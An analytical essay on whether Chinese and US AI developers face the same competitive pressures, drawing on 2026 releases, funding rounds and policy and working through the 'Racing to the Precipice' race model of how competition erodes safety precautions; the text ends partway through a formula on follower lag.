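# Competitive pressure on Chinese and US AI developers, and the prospects for shared safety norms

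## Who the developers are and what the question asks

A few companies, almost all American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such models power chatbots such as ChatGPT and "agents" that write code or do office work with little supervision. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time, and since early 2025 companies in both countries have released new candidates for the frontier every few months. Officials and researchers have proposed common rules for testing these models and holding some back. Whether such rules could work depends partly on why the companies move so quickly, and on whether Chinese and American companies do so for the same reasons.

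### The companies and what they sell

A model of this kind consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model gives useful answers. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot recall it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets users reach the model only through a website or an API (an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests to the model). The developer can then monitor what users do or cut them off.

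The four main US developers mostly offer closed models. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and API access to its GPT models. Anthropic sells its Claude models the same way, along with a programming tool, Claude Code. Google builds Gemini into its search engine and office software and rents it to businesses through its cloud. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, puts its models into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. OpenAI and Google have also published the weights of some smaller models, and Meta published those of its earlier Llama series. But a closed flagship model brings in more money, because its owner can charge for subscriptions, business licences and every token (a fragment of text) the model handles, as DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) explains.

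Chinese developers have a reputation for openness, and DeepSeek comes closest to matching it. It runs a chatbot app and charges businesses for its API. In August, DeepSeek (2026) announced the general release of V4-Pro and introduced prices that fall by half outside peak hours. The weights were posted the same day on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, according to NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 pro 0813* (2026).

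Other Chinese companies sell access to a model before releasing its weights. Moonshot AI, a start-up, offers its Kimi models through a chatbot, a coding tool, an office agent and an API. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised on its Kimi site to release the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed that it had done so. Until the release, K3.1 Pro was in effect a closed model. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, earns money from a subscription for programmers. Subscribers got its newest model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). API access was to come after a safety assessment, and Zhipu planned to open the weights "responsibly", though Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) gave no date. MiniMax sells an API, a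 subscription and a coding agent. It launched its M4 model on 3 December and planned to release the weights some weeks later, according to ifanr's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026).

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, did not publish the weights of its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that customers can use the model only through Alibaba's API and apps, and contrasts this with earlier flagships. But Qwen3.8-Max, from August 2026, was the first model in the Max line whose weights Alibaba published, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), so the company has returned to its earlier practice. It still planned to publish the weights of the smaller Qwen4 models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs the Doubao chatbot and sells its models through its cloud. Its research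 division, Seed, has published some models, including Seed-OSS in 2025, but the company offers its main Doubao models as a service.

### From DeepSeek-R1 to December 2026

The usual starting point is R1, an open-weight model that reasons step by step before it answers. DeepSeek released it on 20 January 2025 (DeepSeek, 2025), and it drew worldwide attention because US developers had until then seemed well ahead. The table lists some of the main Chinese releases since then alongside US models that customers could already use.

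| Date | Chinese release | US models on offer at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Mid-July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon |
| 16 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra |
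| 3 December 2026 | MiniMax M4 | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 |

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) is the source for the October line-up, which was out of date within weeks because Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Meta had joined the competition on 12 October with Muse Wonder. At the start of December, the strongest public US models were Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and the main Chinese contenders were Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen4-Max and M4. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reported that Zhipu's management expected to launch GLM-5.5, about four times the size of the model underlying GLM-5.4, before the end of December.

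### Compute, distillation and safety policies

Compute is the processing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Besides the final training run, they need it to serve customers and run experiments. MiniMax says reinforcement learning (a stage in which the model practises tasks and gets a reward for success) and evaluation account for 30–40% of its spending on research and development. Chinese developers cannot buy as much compute as they want because US export controls limit sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. MiniMax wrote of "persistent compute constraints" in its account of M4, and adapted the model to run on chips from Huawei and from T-Head, Alibaba's chip unit.

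Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and, where it can, the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model on this data. Zhu Wenjia, a manager at ByteDance's Seed, told an audience on 3 December 2026 that distillation is the easiest choice for a company that wants a fairly strong model within months. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) reports that Seed discussed distillation and decided against it. Zhu explained that a few trillion tokens of distilled data improve a model quickly but hide whether the team's own earlier training was any good, and that the team never learns how to make such data itself. Anthropic and OpenAI say that Chinese companies have distilled their models on a large scale, and Beijing rejects the charge.

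A frontier safety policy is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most include a red line, a level of risk the developer says it must not cross. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have had such policies for years. DeepSeek published one in December 2026, with conditions on releasing weights, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

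### Five sources of pressure

Capability-escalation pressure is any incentive that leads a developer to build or release a more capable model sooner than it otherwise would. Nobody can observe when DeepSeek would have finished V4 in a world without Moonshot, so outsiders have to infer the pressure from developers' behaviour. The definition excludes some competitive behaviour, such as halving the price of an existing model, because it doesn't make any model more capable.

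The most familiar source of competitive pressure is rival firms. A developer that fears them brings a launch forward when a competitor announces one, releases a preview before the full model is ready, and advertises its results against named competitors. China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026) reports that DeepSeek presented V4.1-Flash as better than Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and, on some tests, better than Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. MiniMax compared M4 with a narrower field, placing it "at the intelligence frontier of both Chinese and open-source models". A Chinese company that measures itself mainly against domestic rivals may feel more pressure from them than from US developers. A launch date that moved because a rival's did would be much stronger evidence of pressure than these comparisons, which mostly show that companies advertise.

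Investors and customers exert a different kind of pressure. Where it is strongest, we would expect releases to cluster before share sales and funding rounds, companies to promote the next model while launching the current one, and new abilities to appear first where people pay for them, as in coding. Chinese developers' share prices have risen sharply around model releases. Zhipu's shares jumped in June 2026 when it opened the weights of GLM-5.2 (Chang, *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*, 2026). MiniMax's shares rose by more than 19% on 3 December (刘, *MiniMax发布旗舰模型M4*, 2026) and by as much as 48% at one point the next day (Caixin, *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%*, 2026). MiniMax announced M4 only on the evening of the 3rd, so the first rise cannot have been a response to the official launch, though traders may have expected it. OpenAI and Anthropic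 were reportedly preparing to list their shares in 2026, and DW reported similar plans at DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Customers do not always want more capability, though. Alibaba promoted Qwen4-Max partly on cost, saying that the average cost per task on one of its internal tests had fallen from $4.43 to $1.67. Buyers who care mainly about cost give developers a reason to make models cheaper but little reason to make them more powerful.

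Government aims would show up in choices that make poor commercial sense on their own, such as training on domestic chips when better foreign ones are available, building for ministries or the military before paying customers, or timing a launch for an official occasion. According to DW, Washington regards a lead in frontier AI as critical to military, economic and technological power. In China, government services already use domestic models widely. But the same behaviour can have several causes. MiniMax's use of Huawei chips is equally consistent with a national push for self-reliance and with a company using whatever it can find because it cannot get enough Nvidia chips. A government may also slow a release down if it fears accidents or loss of control.

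Another motive is the researchers' own ambition. Many joined the field to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A company with that ambition would fund research with no product in sight and accept commercial setbacks to pursue it. ByteDance is the clearest Chinese example. In 2025 it set up a unit within Seed for long-range work and exempted the unit's staff from performance targets. Zhu conceded that ByteDance still trails OpenAI and Anthropic by a clear margin and might suffer heavily if its approach fails, but said it would keep pursuing the upper limit of intelligence. Zhu was speaking at an event for the company's scholarship programme, where talk of belief and courage also helps with recruitment. The refusal to distil is stronger evidence of ambition, because by Zhu's own account it slowed the company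 down. It also shows that ambition does not always speed up the next release.

The last source is the prospect of AI speeding up AI research. If a good model helps its developer build a better one, being first may bring a larger advantage than it would in an ordinary product market. If two developers stay on the same path, one six months behind the other, the lag remains six months. But if the path gets steeper because each model shortens the work on the next, the difference in their capabilities keeps growing. A developer that expects this would reserve scarce compute for its own researchers even if that left less for customers, use its strongest model internally before selling it (or without selling it), and test its models on AI research. MiniMax's launch post for M4 suggests that it does such testing, since it lists "RSI" among the areas in which the model does well. The abbreviation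 usually stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, but the post does not define it, and a good test result does not show how much of MiniMax's research the model does.

### Three questions inside one

People who ask whether Chinese and US developers are "in the same race" may be asking any of three questions, which can have different answers.

One question is whether the pressures are equally strong. A slow release is poor evidence of weak pressure, because a company that is short of chips may release a model months after its US rivals even though it wanted just as badly to be first. Better evidence would be what a company gave up to go faster, such as weeks of safety testing or a large part of its cash.

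Another question is whether the pressures are of the same kind. Two companies can be under equal pressure to launch, one from shareholders and the other from officials. National averages may mislead here. MiniMax, whose business is selling models, has more in common with Anthropic than with ByteDance, which, like Google, can pay for its research out of advertising. If developers turn out to differ more within each country than between the two, much of the argument should not treat "Chinese developers" as a single group.

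The remaining question is whether the pressures lead to the same risks, which depends heavily on what a developer does with a finished model. If a developer rushes out a closed model that does harm, it can repair the model or switch it off, but it cannot recall an open-weight model after release. However, outsiders can examine an open-weight model, whereas a closed developer can run a dangerous model internally for months without anyone else knowing. Different pressures can also lead to the same risk, since a deadline cuts testing short whether a minister or a shareholder set it.

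A safety norm is a shared expectation about testing, releasing or withholding models. The kind of competitive pressure on developers determines which incentive the norm has to counter, and the strength of that pressure limits how much delay the norm can require before developers start to ignore it. Similar pressures would not make the same norm equally easy for every developer to accept. A rule that developers must always be able to withdraw a dangerous model would require little of OpenAI for a closed flagship model, but it would prohibit DeepSeek's present way of publishing its models.

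## The case that Chinese and US developers are in the same race

On this view, developers in both countries are trying to build AGI, and each stands to lose a great deal if another builds it first. A company's behavior would therefore depend on its position in the race and hardly at all on its nationality. The strongest evidence for this view comes from the founders of Chinese AI companies, who describe AGI as the reason their companies exist.

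### What Chinese founders say they want

In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spent nearly four hours explaining the company to investors. A transcript leaked in July, and *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026) reported that institutions invested in DeepSeek had confirmed it was genuine. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the main path to AGI and that its consumer and business products are by-products. He compared the revenue other companies were chasing to sesame seeds, with a watermelon still to come. DeepSeek would not work on video or 3D generation, because he thought they had little to do with intelligence.

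Liang Wenfeng's expected route to AGI explains why he might care about being early. Last year's step was models that reason before they answer, and this year's is agents. Next he expects models that keep learning while they work, and then a model that can develop its own successor. He also said that DeepSeek builds its models for its own use first and for other users second, because this is the fastest way to AGI, and that a few months' difference in timing matters (elsewhere, *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？*, 2026). He estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the US and had a twentieth of the compute (凤凰网科技, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）*, 2026). He wanted to cut the gap to six months and then to three (林, *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*, 2026).

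Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, told staff in a letter on 11 July 2026 that failing to reach the summit is failure, and announced a two-year plan to pursue AGI instead of short-term revenue (36氪, *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信*, 2026). Tang thinks that whoever first raises the upper limit of intelligence, even slightly, can redefine what every industry can do. The plan includes a system that trains itself and rewrites its own code inside a secure sandbox, so that progress no longer depends on the speed of human engineers. It also includes safety research, with spending on the order of ten billion (presumably yuan) on working out how models reach their decisions. *“巨浪已来”，智谱创始人唐杰内部信曝光，重磅计划公布* (可, 2026) reports these details and describes a letter sent a day earlier, in which MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, promised to take no pay until MiniMax achieves AGI. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, had predicted in March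 that AI research and development would gradually speed up from 2026 on (财联社, *月之暗面杨植麟：大模型训练进入第三个阶段 今年起AI研发会逐渐加速*, 2026).

Shareholders were part of the audience for most of these statements. Some of Zhipu's early investors became free to sell their shares on 8 July, three days before Tang's letter, and Yan was responding to swings in MiniMax's share price. Founders in that position have a strong incentive to promise AGI. But some have also committed their own wealth. The salary Yan is sacrificing is small compared with his shares, but he also pledged shares worth 4% of the company to long-serving staff. Liang put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into DeepSeek.

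### What investors reward

DeepSeek's second round of outside financing is the largest venture investment that any Chinese AI company has received. Press reports at the end of October gave the amount as 105.5 billion yuan (about $16 billion), at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. Company records confirmed the new shareholders in November, as 郭 reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, but the records show that the 31 new investors hold their shares through a partnership that owns 17.265% of the company. That stake is worth about 106 billion yuan at the reported valuation, which is consistent with the reported amount.

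DeepSeek set out to raise 50 billion yuan and increased the target twice. The investors include Tencent, the battery maker CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom. State capital supplied 27% of the money and technology companies 41.9%, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*.

In return, the investors got a financial interest but no vote. IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) calculates that Liang, who controls the partnership's general partner, still holds about 67% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. The first round, in June, had raised about 51 billion yuan on similar terms. 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地* reports that those investors also agreed not to sell for five years. Only the state's AI investment fund, which put in about 1 billion yuan, got voting rights and may sell at any time. In the second round, DeepSeek vetted investors, told them little and refused almost every request to change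 the terms, according to 杨's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). One investor that had negotiated with DeepSeek told 刘 (*梁文锋4小时投资会讲话流出*, 2026) that it stayed out because it could not see how the company would make money or how it would ever sell its stake.

The demand for DeepSeek's shares supports the same-race view, since investors wanted part of a leading developer enough to accept terms that few start-ups could impose. But these investors may not be able to rush DeepSeek. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026) argues that the first round's terms protect Liang from investors who want quick returns. A stock-market listing could weaken that protection, and according to 郭's reporting, DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare one on Shanghai's STAR Market.

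DeepSeek's reasons for raising the money are better evidence of competition than the terms are. Until 2026, it relied entirely on the profits of Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). Rising compute costs and competition for researchers made this harder. Liang told investors that losing his team was the company's biggest risk, and that the financing had largely removed it because staff now had share options. Rivals can therefore put pressure on DeepSeek by offering its staff jobs, even if Liang doesn't care about market share.

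Zhipu is closer to the usual picture of a company under pressure from investors. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its market value rose about tenfold in six months. 36氪 attributes the rise to Zhipu's bet on coding models, the same bet that took Anthropic's annualised revenue from $87 million in January 2024 to more than $47 billion in June 2026. On 9 July Zhipu sold another HK$31.4 billion of shares and said it would spend all the money by the end of 2027, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). Zhipu can't easily slow down after promising to spend that much so quickly. Moonshot, which declined to comment, reportedly filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing around the start of September, while investors competed to buy its existing shares (钛媒体's *杨植麟即将拿到大结果*).

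US developers are exposed in the same way to Chinese releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in July, finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in one public ranking and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* argued that this threatened the US companies' prices, their valuations and the case for spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If investors value OpenAI and Anthropic for being ahead, a strong Chinese model gives both companies a reason to release their next models sooner.

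### Rivalry inside China

Competition among Chinese developers can be as harsh as competition between Chinese and US developers. Liang thinks China has too many companies building foundation models, compared with perhaps three in the US, and that two large and two small ones would be enough. If he is right, most of China's current developers are competing to survive.

Moonshot has felt pressure from both Chinese and US competitors. Its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, came out on the same day in January 2025 as DeepSeek's R1 and got little attention. Moonshot had been spending heavily on advertising, at one point more than 100 million yuan a month, and had already planned its February campaign. *杨植麟的 Taste，梁文锋的克制* (李, 2026) reports that R1 soon changed those plans. But the push to build a reasoning model had come from the US. Flood Sung, a researcher at Moonshot, has said that the team found early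 that long chains of reasoning worked but put them aside because they were slow and expensive. Moonshot gave them priority again only after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024.

DeepSeek has had to adjust too. It set up a product department in October 2026, although Liang had told investors in May that products needed little of the company's attention. According to 李, a skill that attracts press coverage when one model launches may be standard across the industry a few months later.

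### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard explanation of why a race would matter for safety, using a short mathematical model. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

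A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the follower by a lead d. The leader chooses safety s. If the follower stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with probability s, and the follower can expect s(1 − e). To overtake, the follower has to make up the lead by cutting its own safety below s − d. It then wins, but its AI is safe with a probability of at most s − d, so that is the most it can expect. Overtaking pays if

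s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d/e.

The leader therefore can't keep its safety above d/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. It also has no reason to go lower, because its own expected payoff is s. If the lead is larger than e, even complete safety is secure. This gives

leader's safety = min(1, d/e),

which matches the result in the paper. Strictly speaking, the formula gives the safest stable outcome. Two teams that start from complete safety and keep undercutting each other stop there, but every level between d and d/e is also stable once both have settled on it.

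With e = 0.6, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The follower can then expect 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it stays behind and at most 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 if it overtakes, so it gains nothing by trying. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety falls to about 0.17, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 83%. A narrow lead is more dangerous because the follower can overtake by giving up only a little safety, so the leader has to cut its own precautions to deter it. Both teams would do better if both kept complete safety, but then a follower 0.1 behind could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.9.

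To put the lead in months, suppose that full precautions delay a launch by six months and that e is again 0.6 (both numbers are invented). A leader six months ahead can take every precaution. At three months, the gap Liang is aiming for, its safety level is 0.83, and at one month it is 0.28. The danger begins when the lead falls below 3.6 months and grows quickly as the lead shrinks further.

### What the teams know about each other

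The paper's most surprising result is that information makes the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Capabilities are random draws between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is low, teams differ little in skill and cutting safety often decides the race. When it is high, skill usually decides. For two teams with e = 0.6, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

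| What the teams know | μ = 0.5 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 58% | 0% |
| Only their own | 79% | 9% |
| Everyone's | 72% | 19% |

A team that doesn't know how it compares with its rivals can't tell whether cutting safety would put it ahead, so it has less reason to do so. When capabilities are public, two teams that are close know it, and each starts cutting safety to get ahead of the other. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and they rarely win if skill matters a lot. But when skill matters little and enmity is modest, keeping capabilities private is worse than publishing them, as the middle column shows.

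The result concerns information about how capable each team is, so it doesn't imply that developers should share nothing. The model has no term for safety techniques that teams could share, and the paper recommends sharing technologies and building trust as ways to lower enmity. It also acknowledges that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement would need. If the model is right, exchanging methods for testing AI systems is safer than exchanging news of how strong the next system will be.

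### Which assumptions hold

The model has a single race with one prize, which fits the present market badly. A developer whose AI system comes second in October still sells it, and may come first in January. Liang expects OpenAI and Google to keep overtaking each other, and doesn't believe that model companies can take most of the industry's profits. The assumption of one prize would hold only if one release settled the contest for good. This could happen if an AI system that could develop its own successor gave its owner a lead that nobody could close. Liang and Tang both expect AI to develop that ability, so the model may fit the race they think is coming better than the current one.

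Repeated releases also change the incentives, because developers can see whether a rival cut corners last time and respond, which gives them some chance of cooperating. A company can lose customers over a bad release without ending the competition for everyone. But the race model counts only the winner's safety, and an AI system in fifth place can also do harm even if the leader's is safe, especially if anyone can download it.

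When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second-place team. More teams make the race more dangerous only because they make a close second more likely. The average lead is μ/(n + 1) for n teams, so going from two teams to five halves it. This weakens the common argument that Chinese progress makes the leading US company less safe. If another US company is only a few weeks behind the leader, the leader's safety in the model doesn't change when a Chinese developer moves from eight months behind to four.

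The conclusion changes if rivals differ in enmity, which Armstrong and colleagues mention but leave out of their model. The e in the formula is the follower's enmity, so each follower sets its own limit on the leader's safety, and the lowest limit applies. Suppose that a US rival is 0.2 behind the leader with an enmity of 0.4, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9. The US rival would allow a safety level of 0.5 and the Chinese rival only 0.33, although it is further back. How Chinese developers feel about a US win therefore matters a great deal. Tang's statement that anything short of the summit is failure implies an e close to 1, if we take it literally. Liang told investors that DeepSeek wanted no enemies and would gladly help even Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot to do better, which implies a low e, at least towards Chinese companies. Both men had reasons to say these things,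 and neither said how much he would value a safe American AGI.

Developers only partly know each other's capabilities. They publish test scores when they release a model, but keep what they have in-house secret. Axios reported that before K3, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Real developers are therefore between the last two rows of the table.

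The risk also depends on how much speed a developer gains by cutting back on safety. Liang says that compute accounts for all the differences between Chinese and US developers. If so, a Chinese company with a twentieth of the chips can't catch up by skipping a few weeks of tests. Skill and resources would then decide the race (a high μ), and the model predicts much less risk in that case. This would change once the gap was so small that a few weeks could decide who was first.

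The assumptions of a single prize and a single winner don't hold for companies that release several models a year, and the assumption that capabilities are known holds only for released models. The percentages mean little outside the theoretical model. But the mechanism requires only that a developer can get ahead by dropping precautions and cares enough about being ahead to do it.

### If a Chinese developer reaches the frontier

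The same-race view predicts that a Chinese leader would act as a US leader does. It would keep its best model for its own research for a while, sell access to it and hold back the weights. It would test thoroughly if its lead were comfortable and cut corners if it were thin. Because the follower's hostility limits how cautious the leader can be, a Chinese developer narrowly ahead of US companies would be safer if those companies could accept a Chinese win. Much of Washington could not accept one, and US developers would probably ask for looser rules to catch up. Axios described this dilemma in July, saying that tougher safety rules could slow US developers just as China speeds up, while looser ones make a dangerous release more likely.

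The easiest way to test the prediction is to see whether a developer keeps publishing its weights after it takes the lead. A developer that is behind loses little by publishing and gains users and goodwill, but a leader that publishes gives every rival its best model and shrinks its own lead. A leader that cared mainly about winning would therefore stop. Liang has said that DeepSeek's strongest model will also be open. 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026) reports him as also saying that the company will not publish a weaker model while keeping a better one for itself. If DeepSeek took the lead and kept that promise, the same-race view would be wrong about at least one of the most important Chinese developers.

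## The case that Chinese developers face different pressures

Liang's promise to publish DeepSeek's strongest model makes more sense if Chinese developers are competing mainly for something other than the lead in AI capabilities. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, from March 2026, is the fullest statement of this view. It describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, on adoption and on putting AI into cars, phones and robots, partly because they lack chips and partly because government policy encourages this. Such companies still hurry to make a good model cheap enough for everyone to use, but being first to a new ability matters less to them.

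### Few chips and little revenue

Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a summit in January 2026 that US developers had ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings. DeepSeek's record second round of financing, about $16 billion, would cover nine days of that spending. The asset manager William Blair estimates China's AI capital spending at less than 20% of the US level.

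A company short of chips has to choose between training its next model and serving the customers of its current one. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, demand exceeded what its servers could handle, and it stopped taking new subscribers within days, according to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Halving the compute used for each answer would have helped Moonshot as much as doubling the number of chips serving customers. Chinese developers therefore put so much work into designs such as the mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model handles each token. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 71 billion of them per token, down from 95 billion in its predecessor, according to PyTorchKR.

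Customers add to these pressures. *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* argues that when buyers are price-sensitive, a lower cost per task enlarges the market. Fortune (2026) adds that China's profit pool is smaller, so Chinese companies look abroad for revenue. The way Chinese organisations buy software may be part of the explanation. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that cloud utilisation is about 28% in China and 60% in the US. Many state-owned companies and government agencies run software on their own machines. Such organisations are poor customers for an API, but they can download an open-weight model and pay someone to install it.

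### What the models cost

Chinese models are cheaper, though often by less than people claim. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW in July that Chinese companies sell comparable models for a tenth of the US price, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives the same figure for the models released around the Lunar New Year. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, collected the prices for July 2026. The last column of the table shows the cost of running each model through the same tests, which is a fairer comparison because some models use many more tokens to reach an answer.

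| Model | Country | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | US | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | China | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | US | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |

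GLM-5.2 roughly fits Graylin's claim, since testing it cost about an eighth as much as testing Fable 5. But Kimi K3 does not fit the claim, and the cheapest model in the table is American. Testing Kimi K3 cost 43% as much as testing Fable 5 and 71% as much as testing GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it used about twice as many tokens as the median model.

Eighteen months earlier, DeepSeek had priced R1 at about a twenty-seventh of OpenAI's o1-preview. Moonshot also had a model close to the frontier, but chose to charge more for it. Low prices therefore depend on the company as well as the country. Liang said DeepSeek made an earlier round of price cuts, in May 2024, because its costs had fallen and everyone should be able to afford AI. Winning users was not the main aim, according to 李. Alibaba better fits the usual picture of a company competing on price. According to Stan, it charges $1.50 per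 million input tokens for Qwen4-Max, half of what Moonshot asked for K3.

### What Beijing rewards

Chinese officials mostly measure success in AI by how many people and companies use it. China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), set the targets for the "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. It wants new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It also wants research on cheaper ways to train and run models, and it encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards course credits.

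The Five-Year Plan that followed in March 2026 largely repeats AI Plus. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) finds one reference to AGI in the plan, a call for "exploring pathways", and points out that the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. Johanna Costigan notes in the DigiChina forum that the government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI, and infers that Beijing considers the goal worthwhile but not pressing. The Caixin commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

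These aims influence developers mainly through financial incentives. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management gives examples in the same forum. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when government bodies compare bids, and some data centres that use Chinese chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for power. Zhipu adapted its models to Huawei's chips before the plan was final because public-sector contracts had in effect begun to require it. According to Sun, the state makes some choices more profitable than others but does not tell companies which models to build.

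When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings. That decision made Chinese developers' chip shortage worse, and it is the best evidence that Beijing has different priorities. A government that wanted above all to reach AGI first would probably have let its developers buy every chip they could. But such a government might also have limited imports if it expected a long race and feared that Washington would cut off the supply again.

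The policy documents are weaker evidence of different pressures. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, compared the Chinese plan with the US government's AI Action Plan and found "striking similarities". Both governments want to speed up AI development, spread its use and support open-source models. The Chinese plan also refers to winning the strategic initiative in fierce international competition.

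### The economics of following

Much of this behaviour would make sense for any company in second place, whatever its country. Nobody knows in advance which research ideas will work, so the leader pays for failures as well as successes. Suppose one idea in four succeeds and each costs $100 million to try at full scale. A success then costs the leader $400 million on average, while a follower that waits to see which idea the leader turns into a product pays about $100 million. Moonshot did something similar when it waited for OpenAI's o1 before prioritising a reasoning model.

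The follower also pays less because it comes later. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The "access effect" makes a given level of performance cheaper, so more developers can reach it. The "performance effect" improves what a given budget can buy, so the biggest spender can stay ahead. The paper cites estimates that AI chips double their performance per dollar about every two years, and that the compute needed for a given result in image recognition halved every nine months. At these combined rates, the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 3.6 each year, so a training run that costs the leader $1 billion today would cost a follower about $280 million next year and $80 million the year after.

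The length of the lag follows from similar arithmetic. Let effective compute be the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If it grows by a factor g each year for both companies, and the follower has a share r of the leader's, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

L = ln(1/r) / ln(g) years.

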